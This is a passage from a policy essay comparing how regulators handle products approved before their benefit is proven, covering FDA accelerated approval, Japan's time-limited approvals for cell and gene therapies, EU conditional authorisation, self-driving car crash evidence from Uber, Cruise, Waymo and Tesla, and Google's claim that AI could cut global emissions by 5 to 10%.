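Very rare diseases raise a different problem for the rules. In September 2025 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Forzinity for Barth syndrome, which fewer than 150 living Americans have, before the company had started enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial. The company had planned to pay for that trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review, which it would receive only if the drug was approved. Requiring evidence before approval can stop a small company from ever producing any, so some exceptions seem reasonable, but each one gives up the protection the reform was meant to provide.

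The FDA has also started to examine the surrogates. BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh’s biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025) reported that Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said in October 2025 that the agency would compare the surrogates behind past accelerated approvals with what later happened to patients. This could be one of the most useful reforms, because it would show which early measurements deserve trust, but Tidmarsh left the agency within days of announcing it.

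In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which formally combine new results with what researchers already know. These methods could make trials smaller, particularly for rare diseases, but they don't necessarily involve the looser standards that Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend for lethal diseases. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the draft's first approach to trial design is to calibrate a Bayesian trial to the conventional error rate.

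By May 2026, the FDA had still not finalised its 2024 draft guidance on accelerated approval (Clinical Leader, 2026). In October it announced a plan to "reimagine" how it regulates drugs for rare diseases, which should lead to more flexible reviews, according to Jensen (2026) in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*. The agency has lacked a permanent leader since Marty Makary resigned as commissioner. On 30 November the health secretary announced another acting commissioner. Some analysts quoted by Gardner (2026) in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* doubt that there will be a permanent one before President Trump's term ends. Most of the powers in the 2022 law are optional, and an agency with unsettled leadership and policies may be slow to use them against a company that resists.

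Tightening accelerated approval could also push companies towards routes with fewer conditions. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* summarises a July 2026 study in the medical journal JAMA, which found that most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, and that these rested on surrogates too. A drug with regular approval doesn't have to pass a confirmatory trial to keep it. Under accelerated approval, the regulator at least records that a benefit is unproven and names someone who must prove it. But the regulator still has to act if the proof doesn't come. Approvals that expire automatically, such as Japan's for some cell and gene therapies, are meant to avoid this weakness.

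## Japan's time-limited approvals for cell and gene therapies

Since November 2014, companies in Japan have been able to sell some cell and gene therapies for a fixed number of years before proving that they work. To keep selling a therapy, a company must apply again before the term ends. According to Japan's health ministry (MHLW), the approval does not continue if the evidence fails to confirm a benefit. This reverses the default under US accelerated approval, where a drug stays on sale until the FDA removes it.

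Japan grants *conditional and time-limited approval* only to *regenerative medical products*, a legal category that covers living cells, tissues grown from them and gene therapies. Cells vary from one patient or donor to the next, which makes large, uniform trials difficult. The first term of an approval can last up to seven years.

For an ordinary approval, the ministry must find that a product works. For a time-limited approval, it only has to presume that the product works, and the product must not seem too harmful to be worth using. A paper for Chuikyo (2026), the council that advises on what public insurance covers, quotes official guidance on when to presume a benefit. If a disease is progressive and irreversible and existing drugs no longer help much, clinically meaningful results in some of the treated patients can be enough. The company bears the burden of proof throughout, but the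 standard of proof is low at first and rises later.

By November 2026 three products had reached the end of their terms, and the ministry had fully approved one of them.

### HeartSheet

HeartSheet was a treatment for severe heart failure caused by poor blood supply to the heart. Its maker, Terumo, grew cells from the patient's thigh muscle into thin sheets, and surgeons opened the chest and laid five of the sheets on the heart. In September 2015 the ministry approved it for five years, based on a trial with seven patients and no control group.

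Terumo then had to follow every patient who received HeartSheet and compare them with similar patients who had not. Signing contracts with hospitals took longer than expected, so in January 2019 the ministry extended the approval's term to eight years. According to the *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) from PMDA, the agency that reviews products for the ministry, surgeons took muscle from 60 patients, but only 49 received the sheets, mainly because some patients' cells failed quality checks. The control group had 102 patients.

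Of the patients who received HeartSheet, 20% died, compared with 28% of the controls, but the controls were ten years older on average. After adjusting for age and eight other characteristics, Terumo found that patients with HeartSheet died of heart-related causes at 1.9 times the rate of the controls. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 4.4, so the difference could be due to chance, but a large benefit was very unlikely.

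Terumo argued that other measures showed a benefit. Before surgery, nearly all the patients had symptoms at rest or during light activity. A year later only 26% did, compared with 65% of the controls. But doctors and patients knew who had received the sheets, which can affect how people rate symptoms. When a central laboratory measured how well the patients' hearts pumped after six months, 7.9% of HeartSheet patients had clearly improved, compared with 16.5% of the controls.

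The ministry's advisers rejected HeartSheet in July 2024, ten months after Terumo applied for full approval. Terumo then planned to take it off the market, according to Citeline's *HeartSheet's Challenges And Withdrawal Hurt Japan's Cell Therapy Hopes*. The FDA had needed nearly four years to remove Makena after the drug's trial failed. The Japanese ministry could act faster partly because it needed only an inconclusive result, not proof that HeartSheet was useless.

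HeartSheet was on the market for almost nine years. Eleven of the 60 patients died, and a link to HeartSheet remained possible in six cases. The extension exposed more people to chest surgery, but without it Terumo would have had too few patients to learn much from.

### Collategene and Stemirac

Collategene is a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries. Its main trial had only about 40 patients but included a placebo group. The ministry gave it a five-year approval in March 2019, and its maker, AnGes, applied for full approval in 2023. But the follow-up of patients treated after approval did not reproduce the trial results, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) explains in the Japanese news article *Panel Backs Full Approval of Stemirac*. AnGes withdrew its application in June 2024. Citeline's *AnGes To Withdraw, Refile HGF Gene Therapy In Japan* reported that the company planned to reapply.

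Collategene's five-year term ended in March 2024, but its approval lapsed only on 27 June, after AnGes withdrew its application. An approval evidently continues while the ministry considers an application made in time. This is reasonable, since a company should not lose its product because officials are slow, but it means that companies only have to apply by the deadline. Terumo applied in the last month of HeartSheet's term and kept its approval for most of another year.

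Stemirac, made by Nipro, treats recent spinal cord injuries with stem cells from the patient's bone marrow. Nipro multiplies the cells, and doctors return them through a drip. Doctors grade these injuries from A, the most severe, to E, which is normal. In the trial behind Stemirac's approval in December 2018, 12 of 13 patients improved by at least one grade, including five of the six with grade A injuries. But people often recover some function in the months after a spinal injury. The trial, run at a single hospital, had no control group, so nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the cells.

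The follow-up study was better. It compared 27 patients with grade A injuries who received Stemirac with 54 who did not, and 63 patients with grade B or C injuries who received it with 125 who did not. Grade A patients had to improve by two grades to count as a success. Nipro said its own analysis had confirmed that Stemirac worked, and applied for full approval in November 2025, six weeks before the term ended.

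A ministry panel backed the application on 15 October 2026, and Pharma Japan reported full approval a month later. Stemirac is the first product to pass the second test. But the panel met in private, and nobody had published the results when Akinai wrote three days later. The health minister praised Stemirac as groundbreaking and mentioned patients who could walk again. Such cases are encouraging, but the comparison with untreated patients is needed to show whether Stemirac was responsible.

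### Products from reprogrammed stem cells

In March 2026 Japan approved two products made from *induced pluripotent stem cells* (iPS cells), which are adult cells reprogrammed so that they can turn into almost any kind of cell. Both approvals last seven years.

One of them, RiHEART, is for much the same patients as HeartSheet. Surgeons lay sheets of heart muscle cells, grown from a donor's iPS cells, on the patient's heart. PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2026) shows that the evidence was thin. The trial had eight patients and no control group, and its main measure was whether their hearts pumped better after six months. On ultrasound, two patients had improved, three had got worse and three were about the same. CT scans, which are more precise, did not confirm either improvement.

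PMDA relied more on other results. After a year, four of the eight patients could take in at least 10% more oxygen during hard exercise, which tends to go with a better outlook in heart failure. All eight had milder symptoms. The reviewers acknowledged that rehabilitation, changes in medication or the patients' motivation might explain some of these improvements. HeartSheet's patients had also reported much milder symptoms, but they did not turn out to live longer.

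The other product is Amchepry, which Sumitomo Pharma (2026) sells for Parkinson's patients whose drugs no longer work well enough. Surgeons implant young nerve cells meant to replace the dopamine-producing cells the disease destroys. According to Parkinson's NSW's *Japan Approves First Stem-Cell Therapy for Parkinson’s Disease*, Kyoto University tested the treatment on seven patients and followed them for two years. There were no serious safety concerns, and four patients' symptoms improved.

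Sumitomo Pharma says its top priority is the follow-up trial, and that only suitably equipped hospitals will offer the treatment. According to News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital*, the first patient after approval, a woman in her 50s, had her operation in early October, which was seven months into the seven-year term.

### Who pays for the experiment

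In December 2015, soon after HeartSheet's approval, an editorial in *Nature* complained that Japan was making patients pay for clinical trials. Companies normally pay for the trials that test whether their products work, but under Japan's scheme patients and public insurance buy the product while the company is still testing it. In 2019, the official price of one Stemirac treatment was about 15 million yen, or roughly $135,000. At that price, treating the 90 Stemirac patients in its follow-up study would have cost about 1.35 billion yen. *Japan's Conditional/Time-Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (2025), an article about HeartSheet's failure, warns that the scheme risks endorsing "costly, unclear treatments under national health care".

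The best defence of the scheme is that its patients have few other options and may not live long enough for a large trial to finish. PMDA gives this reason for approving RiHEART. A regulator that approves products on a presumption of effectiveness should also expect some to fail, and on this view the scheme worked as intended when HeartSheet was removed. The ministry's advisers said in 2024 that presuming HeartSheet to be effective had not been inappropriate, even though its benefit was never shown.

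This is a good argument for early access, but it does not explain why the follow-up studies lack randomised control groups. RiHEART's maker, Cuorips, says that a randomised trial would be unethical because the treatment involves opening the chest, and PMDA accepted that the company's proposed study was the only practical one. Opening the chests of patients who receive no cells would be hard to justify, but a randomised trial could avoid sham operations by comparing the treatment with the best available drugs. As with Makena, recruiting patients would be easier before approval than after.

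Chuikyo has focused on price. It called for stricter pricing rules in October 2025 and a month later backed halving the profit allowance in the prices of conditionally approved products, according to headlines listed with Pharma Japan's *AnGes Alters Strategy for Collategene, Halts Japan Sales for Fresh Submission*. Paying less for a presumed benefit than for a proven one seems fair, and it gives companies a reason to finish their studies early. But if the price is too low, a small company may not be able to afford a good study.

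### How much the follow-up studies can show

The usefulness of an expiry date depends on the evidence collected before it. PMDA official Maruyama (2026) listed several of the follow-up plans in the slides *Post-Marketing Surveillance of Regenerative Medical Products*. The table combines these plans with details from PMDA's two reports.

| Product and condition | Evidence at first approval | Follow-up comparison | Main measure | Outcome or end of term |
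|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSheet, heart failure | 7 patients, no controls | 49 treated, 102 not | Heart-related death | Refused in 2024 |
| Stemirac, spinal injury | 13 patients, no controls | 90 treated, 179 not | Grade of injury | Approved in 2026 |
| Delytact, brain cancer | 19 patients, no controls | All treated patients, and earlier patients at the same hospitals | Survival | June 2028 |
| Akuugo, brain injury | 46 treated, 15 with sham surgery | 28 treated, 14 with rehabilitation only | Movement | July 2031 |
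| RiHEART, heart failure | 8 patients, no controls | 75 treated, 150 not | Exercise capacity and heart size | March 2033 |

The HeartSheet result was usable because the study's main measure was death, which is hard to misjudge. A committee of heart specialists from outside the study decided which deaths were heart-related, so the result did not depend entirely on Terumo. But researchers can only adjust for differences between patients that they have measured. When PMDA's outside experts asked about the adjustment, Terumo adjusted for three more characteristics, and the ratio of heart-related deaths rose from 1.9 to 2.3. If the choice of adjustments can move the result that much, it could also make a useless product look slightly helpful.

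RiHEART's follow-up is weaker in this respect. A patient counts as a success if oxygen intake during exercise rises by at least 10% and the heart does not enlarge by 10% or more. Exercise results depend partly on effort, and patients who have had chest surgery in the hope of getting better may try harder. PMDA accepted the heart measurement partly to guard against this, but a patient can pass it without improving. Cuorips also plans to use a significance level of 0.1. If the test is two-sided, as the planned number of patients suggests, a useless product would have a 5% chance of passing by luck, twice the usual figure. The study will also record deaths, but not as its main measure.

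Akuugo's follow-up is in some ways weaker than the trial before approval, which was larger and in which patients did not know whether they had received the cells. That trial also shows that researchers can sometimes use sham surgery, even in the brain.

The companies run all these studies and need enough patients to finish them in time. If few people receive a product, the evidence arrives slowly, and the ministry must either extend the term, as it did for HeartSheet, or judge the product on very little data. A longer first term avoids that choice but allows more years of sales without proof.

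### Yearly renewal in the European Union

The European Union's *conditional marketing authorisation* has a much shorter term of one year. The company must apply to renew it every year until it has supplied the missing evidence. At each renewal, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews whether the benefits still outweigh the risks.

In the scheme's first ten years, from 2006 to 2016, the EU granted 30 conditional authorisations. By the end, it had converted 11 to standard ones, after an average of about four years. Companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional. The EU had not revoked any. This conversion record is better than Japan's, but the EU scheme covers ordinary drugs as well as cell and gene therapies, and many of those drugs had been tested in much larger trials.

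Yearly renewal gives regulators more chances to stop a product, but they may find it easier to wait for one more study. Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received a conditional authorisation in 2014. Two later trials missed their main goals, and in September 2023 EMA's experts recommended against renewal. Families and doctors objected, and the European Commission asked the experts to look again. The authorisation lasted until March 2025, more than ten years in total and longer than HeartSheet's.

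A product can also leave the market when its approval has no expiry date. Alofisel, a stem cell therapy for abnormal passages near the anus in people with Crohn's disease, had a standard EU authorisation, but its maker had to submit the final results of another trial by mid-2024. EMA's *Alofisel withdrawn from the EU market* reports that the therapy left the market after the agency's experts had evaluated those results. Maruyama still listed Alofisel among Japan's approved products in March 2026. Its Japanese approval is ordinary, so it does not lapse if the maker fails to prove the benefit again.

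## Self-driving cars and the promise of fewer road deaths

Developers of self-driving cars promise safer roads, so the natural test of the cars is deaths, which were also the main measure in HeartSheet's follow-up study. Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency NHTSA, argued in 2016 against holding the cars back until they were flawless. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, he noted that 35,200 people had died on US roads the year before and asked how many more would die during the wait.

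Human error causes more than 90% of crashes, and a computer is never drunk, distracted or tired. The 90% figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but it doesn't measure how many new errors a computer would make.

The promise of fewer road deaths is much easier to test than the promise of a cure for cancer. Governments already count road deaths, injuries and miles driven, so a company can compare its cars' record with that of human drivers.

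### How many miles a proof would take

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as that, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−λn), where λ is the death rate per mile. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers, the fleet must go so far without a death that a fleet as dangerous as humans would have only a 5% chance of managing it:

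n = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover about 22 million miles a year, so this would take them 12.5 years. Google's project, which later became the company Waymo, then had 55 cars, which had driven 1.3 million miles in total.

Showing that the cars are better than humans takes far longer. The last row of the table gives the distance the cars would have to drive for an 80% chance of showing a 20% improvement, if they are that much better.

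| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles needed to match it, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed to show a 20% lower rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Road testing can't prove before deployment that self-driving cars will save lives. It can show fairly soon whether they crash less or injure fewer people. Injuries are probably a good proxy for deaths, but a car could avoid hundreds of minor collisions and still fail disastrously in some rare situation.

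Very safe cars would need less test driving to demonstrate their safety. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the approximation behind the larger figures in *Driving to Safety* as inaccurate when crashes are few. By an exact calculation, a fleet that killed 80% fewer people than human drivers would have a good chance of being shown no worse than them after about 580 million miles, even with two deaths over that distance. That is still far more than any company could drive before launch. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

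### The case for not waiting

A year later, Nidhi Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves modelled the effects of allowing self-driving cars on the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the earlier launch saved more lives over the long term in every scenario they modelled. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million extra deaths.

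Launching self-driving cars when they are barely better than human drivers could save many lives, mostly in later years. An early launch gives the fleet time to grow, so that many people already use self-driving cars by the time the cars become very safe. The result therefore depends on how much the cars improve after launch, how quickly people adopt them, and whether crashes turn the public against them.

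A simple calculation with invented numbers, not RAND's model, shows how much each of these matters. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year. If self-driving cars launch now, they start about 10% safer than human drivers, improve steadily to 90% safer after ten years, and take over another 2% of all driving each year. If they launch in ten years instead, they are 90% safer from the start and take over driving at the same rate.

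| Assumption | Lives saved in 30 years by launching now | Lives saved in 30 years by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 324,000 | 151,000 |
| Cars launched now stay only 10% safer | 37,000 | 151,000 |
| After the wait, uptake is 5% a year | 324,000 | 378,000 |
| A scandal stops the early cars after 3 years, and they start again from nothing 12 years later | 88,000 | 151,000 |

In the first row, launching now saves 173,000 more lives, but only 29,000 of them in the first ten years. The advantage disappears if approval removes the pressure to improve, if people switch in large numbers to cars that have a better record, or if an early disaster ends deployment. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that the backlash from a crash could "put a stop to the industry". But if cars can only become very safe by driving on public roads, waiting is even worse than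 the table suggests.

*Driving to Safety* also implies that the 10% rule from RAND's other study would be hard to apply. By its formula, showing that self-driving cars cause 10% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 51 billion miles of driving. A regulator who adopted the rule would have to apply it to crashes instead of deaths, which would still take about 290 million miles, or rely on simulations and the developer's word.

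### Staged permits and crash reports

California allows self-driving cars onto its roads in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for public use. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. The stages resemble the phases of a drug trial, except that a company can reach the last one without proving that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

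The scheme did produce crash data. From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report any crash that caused injury or damage, however slight. NHTSA issued a similar national order in 2021, and its public files became the main source for independent research.

The federal reports were hard to use at first because companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot, while human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police. In June 2025 NHTSA raised its reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers. But it has never required companies to report how many miles they drive, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without that number.

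### Uber and Cruise

Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco in December 2016 without the state's permit. The DMV cancelled the registrations of its 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them and the state required no such permit.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on the safety driver to step in, but the driver was looking at her phone.

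Investigators blamed the driver's inattention most directly, but also faulted Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's lack of oversight. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had California permits for its robotaxis. In 2023 it published a comparison in which its cars, over their first million driverless miles, had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

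Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV said Cruise had shown it only the part of the video before the dragging, while Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play it all over a poor internet connection but had not told the officials about the dragging. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, admitted in a deal with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and lost its funding from General Motors.

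The DMV took 22 days to get Cruise's driverless cars off the road, far less time than the FDA needed to remove Makena. This was possible because Cruise needed a permit, so it could not keep operating while its lawyers argued. But the episode shows how much the evidence depends on companies describing their own crashes honestly.

These two crashes had some of the effect that RAND had feared. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) says that the crashes reduced public confidence and were enough to shut down both companies' programmes. The industry as a whole survived because Waymo kept going.

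### What Waymo's record shows

On 24 September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in its five main service areas, they were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. They were also in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

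Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had by using police records and mileage for the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of them. By March 2026, the estimated human rate was 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate was 0.71. Serious crashes are much rarer, and Waymo had three, compared with about 50 expected for human drivers.

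Each step is defensible, but Waymo chose all of them. The adjustment for unreported crashes matters less than one might suspect. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.66 and the reduction would be 73% instead of 82%.

The best independent check is the study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases where the automation was off, which left 736 crashes involving several companies. They read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, leaving aside the car's expensive sensors and famous name. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard, even though the researchers counted every "maybe" as a yes.

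Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these crashes over 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. More than half of its miles were in Phoenix, but the difference is still 67% when the human rates are weighted by Waymo's mix of cities. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

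The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco, though both show a large reduction in injury crashes there. The IIHS team found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds and about 76% fewer injury crashes, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. The team compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo compares itself with drivers on the busy streets it uses most. Even before Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes, its crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is nearly four times the team's. Waymo's approach is probably fairer in principle, since crowded streets are more dangerous for everyone, but it makes the result depend more on a model.

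### What the comparison leaves out

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS team's 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crashes from all operators and found that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often crashes injure people. They don't explain the lower crash rate or the fall in injuries to pedestrians. But empty cars also add traffic. If a robotaxi drove a mile empty for every mile with a passenger, a crash rate 68% lower per mile would be only 36% lower per passenger mile.

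The researchers also depend on the companies' own descriptions of crashes. Jang used a language model to analyze these descriptions and compared its answers with the recorded points of impact. The impact data indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model's answers, based on the operators' accounts, matched in only seven of them. The IIHS team had to rely on similar descriptions, some of them partly blacked out.

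Other critics object to using the average human driver as the baseline. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers that standard far too low, and the average does include drunk and distracted drivers. The average is still the right comparison for deciding whether to replace today's drivers, but a sober and attentive driver would be a better standard for how good a robotaxi should be. The human average also improves over time, partly because cars improve. The US death rate per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

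The insurers' trade association NAMIC says in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) that it still needs credible data on claims, including repair costs and who caused each crash. Waymo has published a claims study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that also found large reductions, but it is unlikely to satisfy everyone because Waymo co-wrote it.

Crash rates can miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and CBT News noted in 2026 that the company was expanding despite a string of recalls. Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston that August, but its published comparison includes neither city. A good record in Phoenix isn't enough to show that its robotaxis are safe on Houston's roads.

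The original promise was fewer deaths, and the evidence for that is the thinnest. None of the crashes in the IIHS study's Waymo data was fatal. But human drivers in those areas would have had only about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, so a fleet no better than human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having none. Over 270 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes.

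Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes since then, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit several stopped vehicles, among them an empty Waymo. In August 2026, after the period covered by Waymo's latest figures, a man died in Dallas when a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and its results for that combined category are very good. Its cars probably also kill fewer people than human drivers do, but this is still an inference from injuries.

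### Tesla and the gap in federal law

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised self-driving cars for about a decade, but the company has disclosed much less than Waymo. Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began offering some rides without one in early 2026. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), Tesla's cars had driven only 380,000 miles without supervision by late July 2026. Human drivers would have about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance at the rate in the IIHS study, so even a record with no crashes would be very weak evidence of safety.

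The safety statistics that Tesla promotes mostly concern cars whose drivers must watch the road and take over when necessary. They measure how well the driver and the software do together, so they can't show how safe the software would be alone. In its 2025 reports to NHTSA about robotaxi crashes, Tesla withheld the descriptions as confidential. The IIHS team's method depends on those descriptions, so nobody could apply it to Tesla's cars. In California, Tesla had a permit only for testing with a driver and reported no autonomous test miles from 2020 to 2025. Both companies appeal to the same promise, but Waymo's record is therefore no evidence that Tesla's cars are safe.

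Federal law does little to close this gap. US carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate or order a recall afterwards, but it does not approve cars before they go on sale. None of those standards tests how well software drives. Congress has considered national rules for self-driving cars since 2017. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill introduced in early 2026, proposed that developers prepare a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their cars are safe. It also proposed letting each company sell up to 90,000 cars a year without standard features such as a steering wheel, up from 2,500.

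The crash-reporting requirement is an order from NHTSA, so the agency can narrow it without a vote in Congress. In November 2026, Jang found that still only a few operators published their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who accepts that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but says the data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles every month, by place and by whether a human was supervising. Companies already have these numbers, so reporting them would take little work, and researchers could then test each company's promise separately.

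### The people who never agreed to the test

Passengers choose to get into a robotaxi, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers don't choose to share the road with it. Hansson's condition for imposing a risk on people is that it should be part of a fair system from which they also benefit. Whether robotaxis meet this condition depends on the company and the year.

Herzberg got no benefit from Uber's test. In 2018 nobody had evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers, so any benefit would go to future road users. The only safeguard was a safety driver whom Uber supervised poorly, and a medical ethics committee would have asked what happened if that safeguard failed. Even if public testing was necessary, Uber did not need to test with the emergency braking switched off and only one person watching.

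A pedestrian in San Francisco today is in a better position because, by Waymo's figures, its cars are much less likely to injure her than the human drivers they replace. That is a direct benefit, but the independent evidence for it is still weak. The IIHS team had data on only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes. For cyclists, Waymo's crash rate was 19% higher than the human rate, with a confidence interval from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's own comparison covers far more miles, so it is worth repeating independently.

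Supporters of self-driving cars think the public expects too much of them. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who leads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expected these cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills tens of thousands a year. He is right about the number of deaths, but cities have often objected over who gets to decide. In August 2023 San Francisco officials asked the state to hold back the expansion of robotaxis, which had been getting in the way of fire engines. The state's Public Utilities Commission approved it anyway, less than two months before the Cruise crash.

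eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that after Waymo cars killed animals in San Francisco, city supervisor Jackie Fielder urged California to let residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their communities. A local vote could block cars that would save lives in that city, and people passing through would have no say. But San Francisco voters could now look at Waymo's record and ask Tesla for its own, while voters in Tempe in 2018 would have had almost no evidence to judge by.

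## The claim that AI will cut more emissions than it causes

In November 2023 Google announced that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. *Accelerating climate action with AI* (Matias and Brandt, 2023), a post on the company's blog, took the figure from a report Google wrote with Boston Consulting Group (BCG). AI runs in data centres, which use a lot of electricity, much of it from coal and gas. If AI prevents more emissions than it causes, people who care about the climate should arguably want more data centres.

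Nobody can count avoided emissions the way people count the crashes behind Waymo's safety claims, so any figure for the emissions AI saves depends on an estimate of what the world would have emitted without AI.

### Where Google's figure came from

The report's wording was more cautious than the blog's. Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Climate Action with AI*, wrote that AI could "unlock insights that could help mitigate" 5 to 10% of emissions. According to BCG, Google commissioned and co-wrote the report. The report cites a 2021 BCG study for the figure.

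That study, *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI* by Degot, Duranton and colleagues, is a short article on BCG's website. It says that AI can reduce emissions by 5 to 10% "in our experience with clients". It then applies this percentage to all the world's emissions, about 53 billion tonnes a year, to get a reduction of 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes. It doesn't say how many clients this experience covers or how anyone measured their reductions.

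The article describes two clients, and neither cut its emissions by as much as 5%. A steelmaker cut its emissions by 3%, though BCG says the company had already made good progress before using AI. A "major European oil and gas company" cut its emissions by 1 to 1.5%, or at most 5,500 tonnes a year. That would put its total emissions at only about 350,000 tonnes, so the percentage presumably covers a small part of the company's operations.

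Even if typical clients did cut their emissions by 5 to 10%, large companies that hire consultants to do this are not representative of the world. Much of the world's emissions come from cattle, cleared forests and the chemistry of making cement. The 2023 report also counts "advanced analytics" as AI, which can mean fairly ordinary statistics.

The claim became firmer as people repeated it. The 2021 article gave no date for the reduction, but the 2023 report added "by 2030". A month later Google's Kate Brandt and BCG's global chair, Rich Lesser, wrote in Fortune (2023) that "research shows" AI could mitigate 5 to 10% of emissions. BCG's *AI Could Be Humanity’s Last Chance to Meet Climate Goals* (2023) quotes their conclusion that enabling AI through policy may be "one of the most impactful climate actions we can take today". Brandt and Lesser were using an estimate based on the consultants'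 experience with clients to argue that governments should favour AI.

Google repeated the figure in its 2024 environmental report, which also showed that the company's emissions had risen 48% since 2019, according to The Independent's *Google blames AI for growing emissions that threaten its climate goals*. Ketan Joshi, the clean energy analyst who traced the figure to the 2021 article, found Google still using it in April 2025 in policy proposals for the European Union.

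### Joshi's audit of 154 claims

Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, checked whether other claims of this kind had better evidence. He used eight prominent sources: two chapters of a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy; four Microsoft publications; a Google sustainability report; and a 2025 paper by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues. He found 154 statements in these sources that some use of AI reduces emissions. For each, he recorded the type of AI and the strongest evidence cited.

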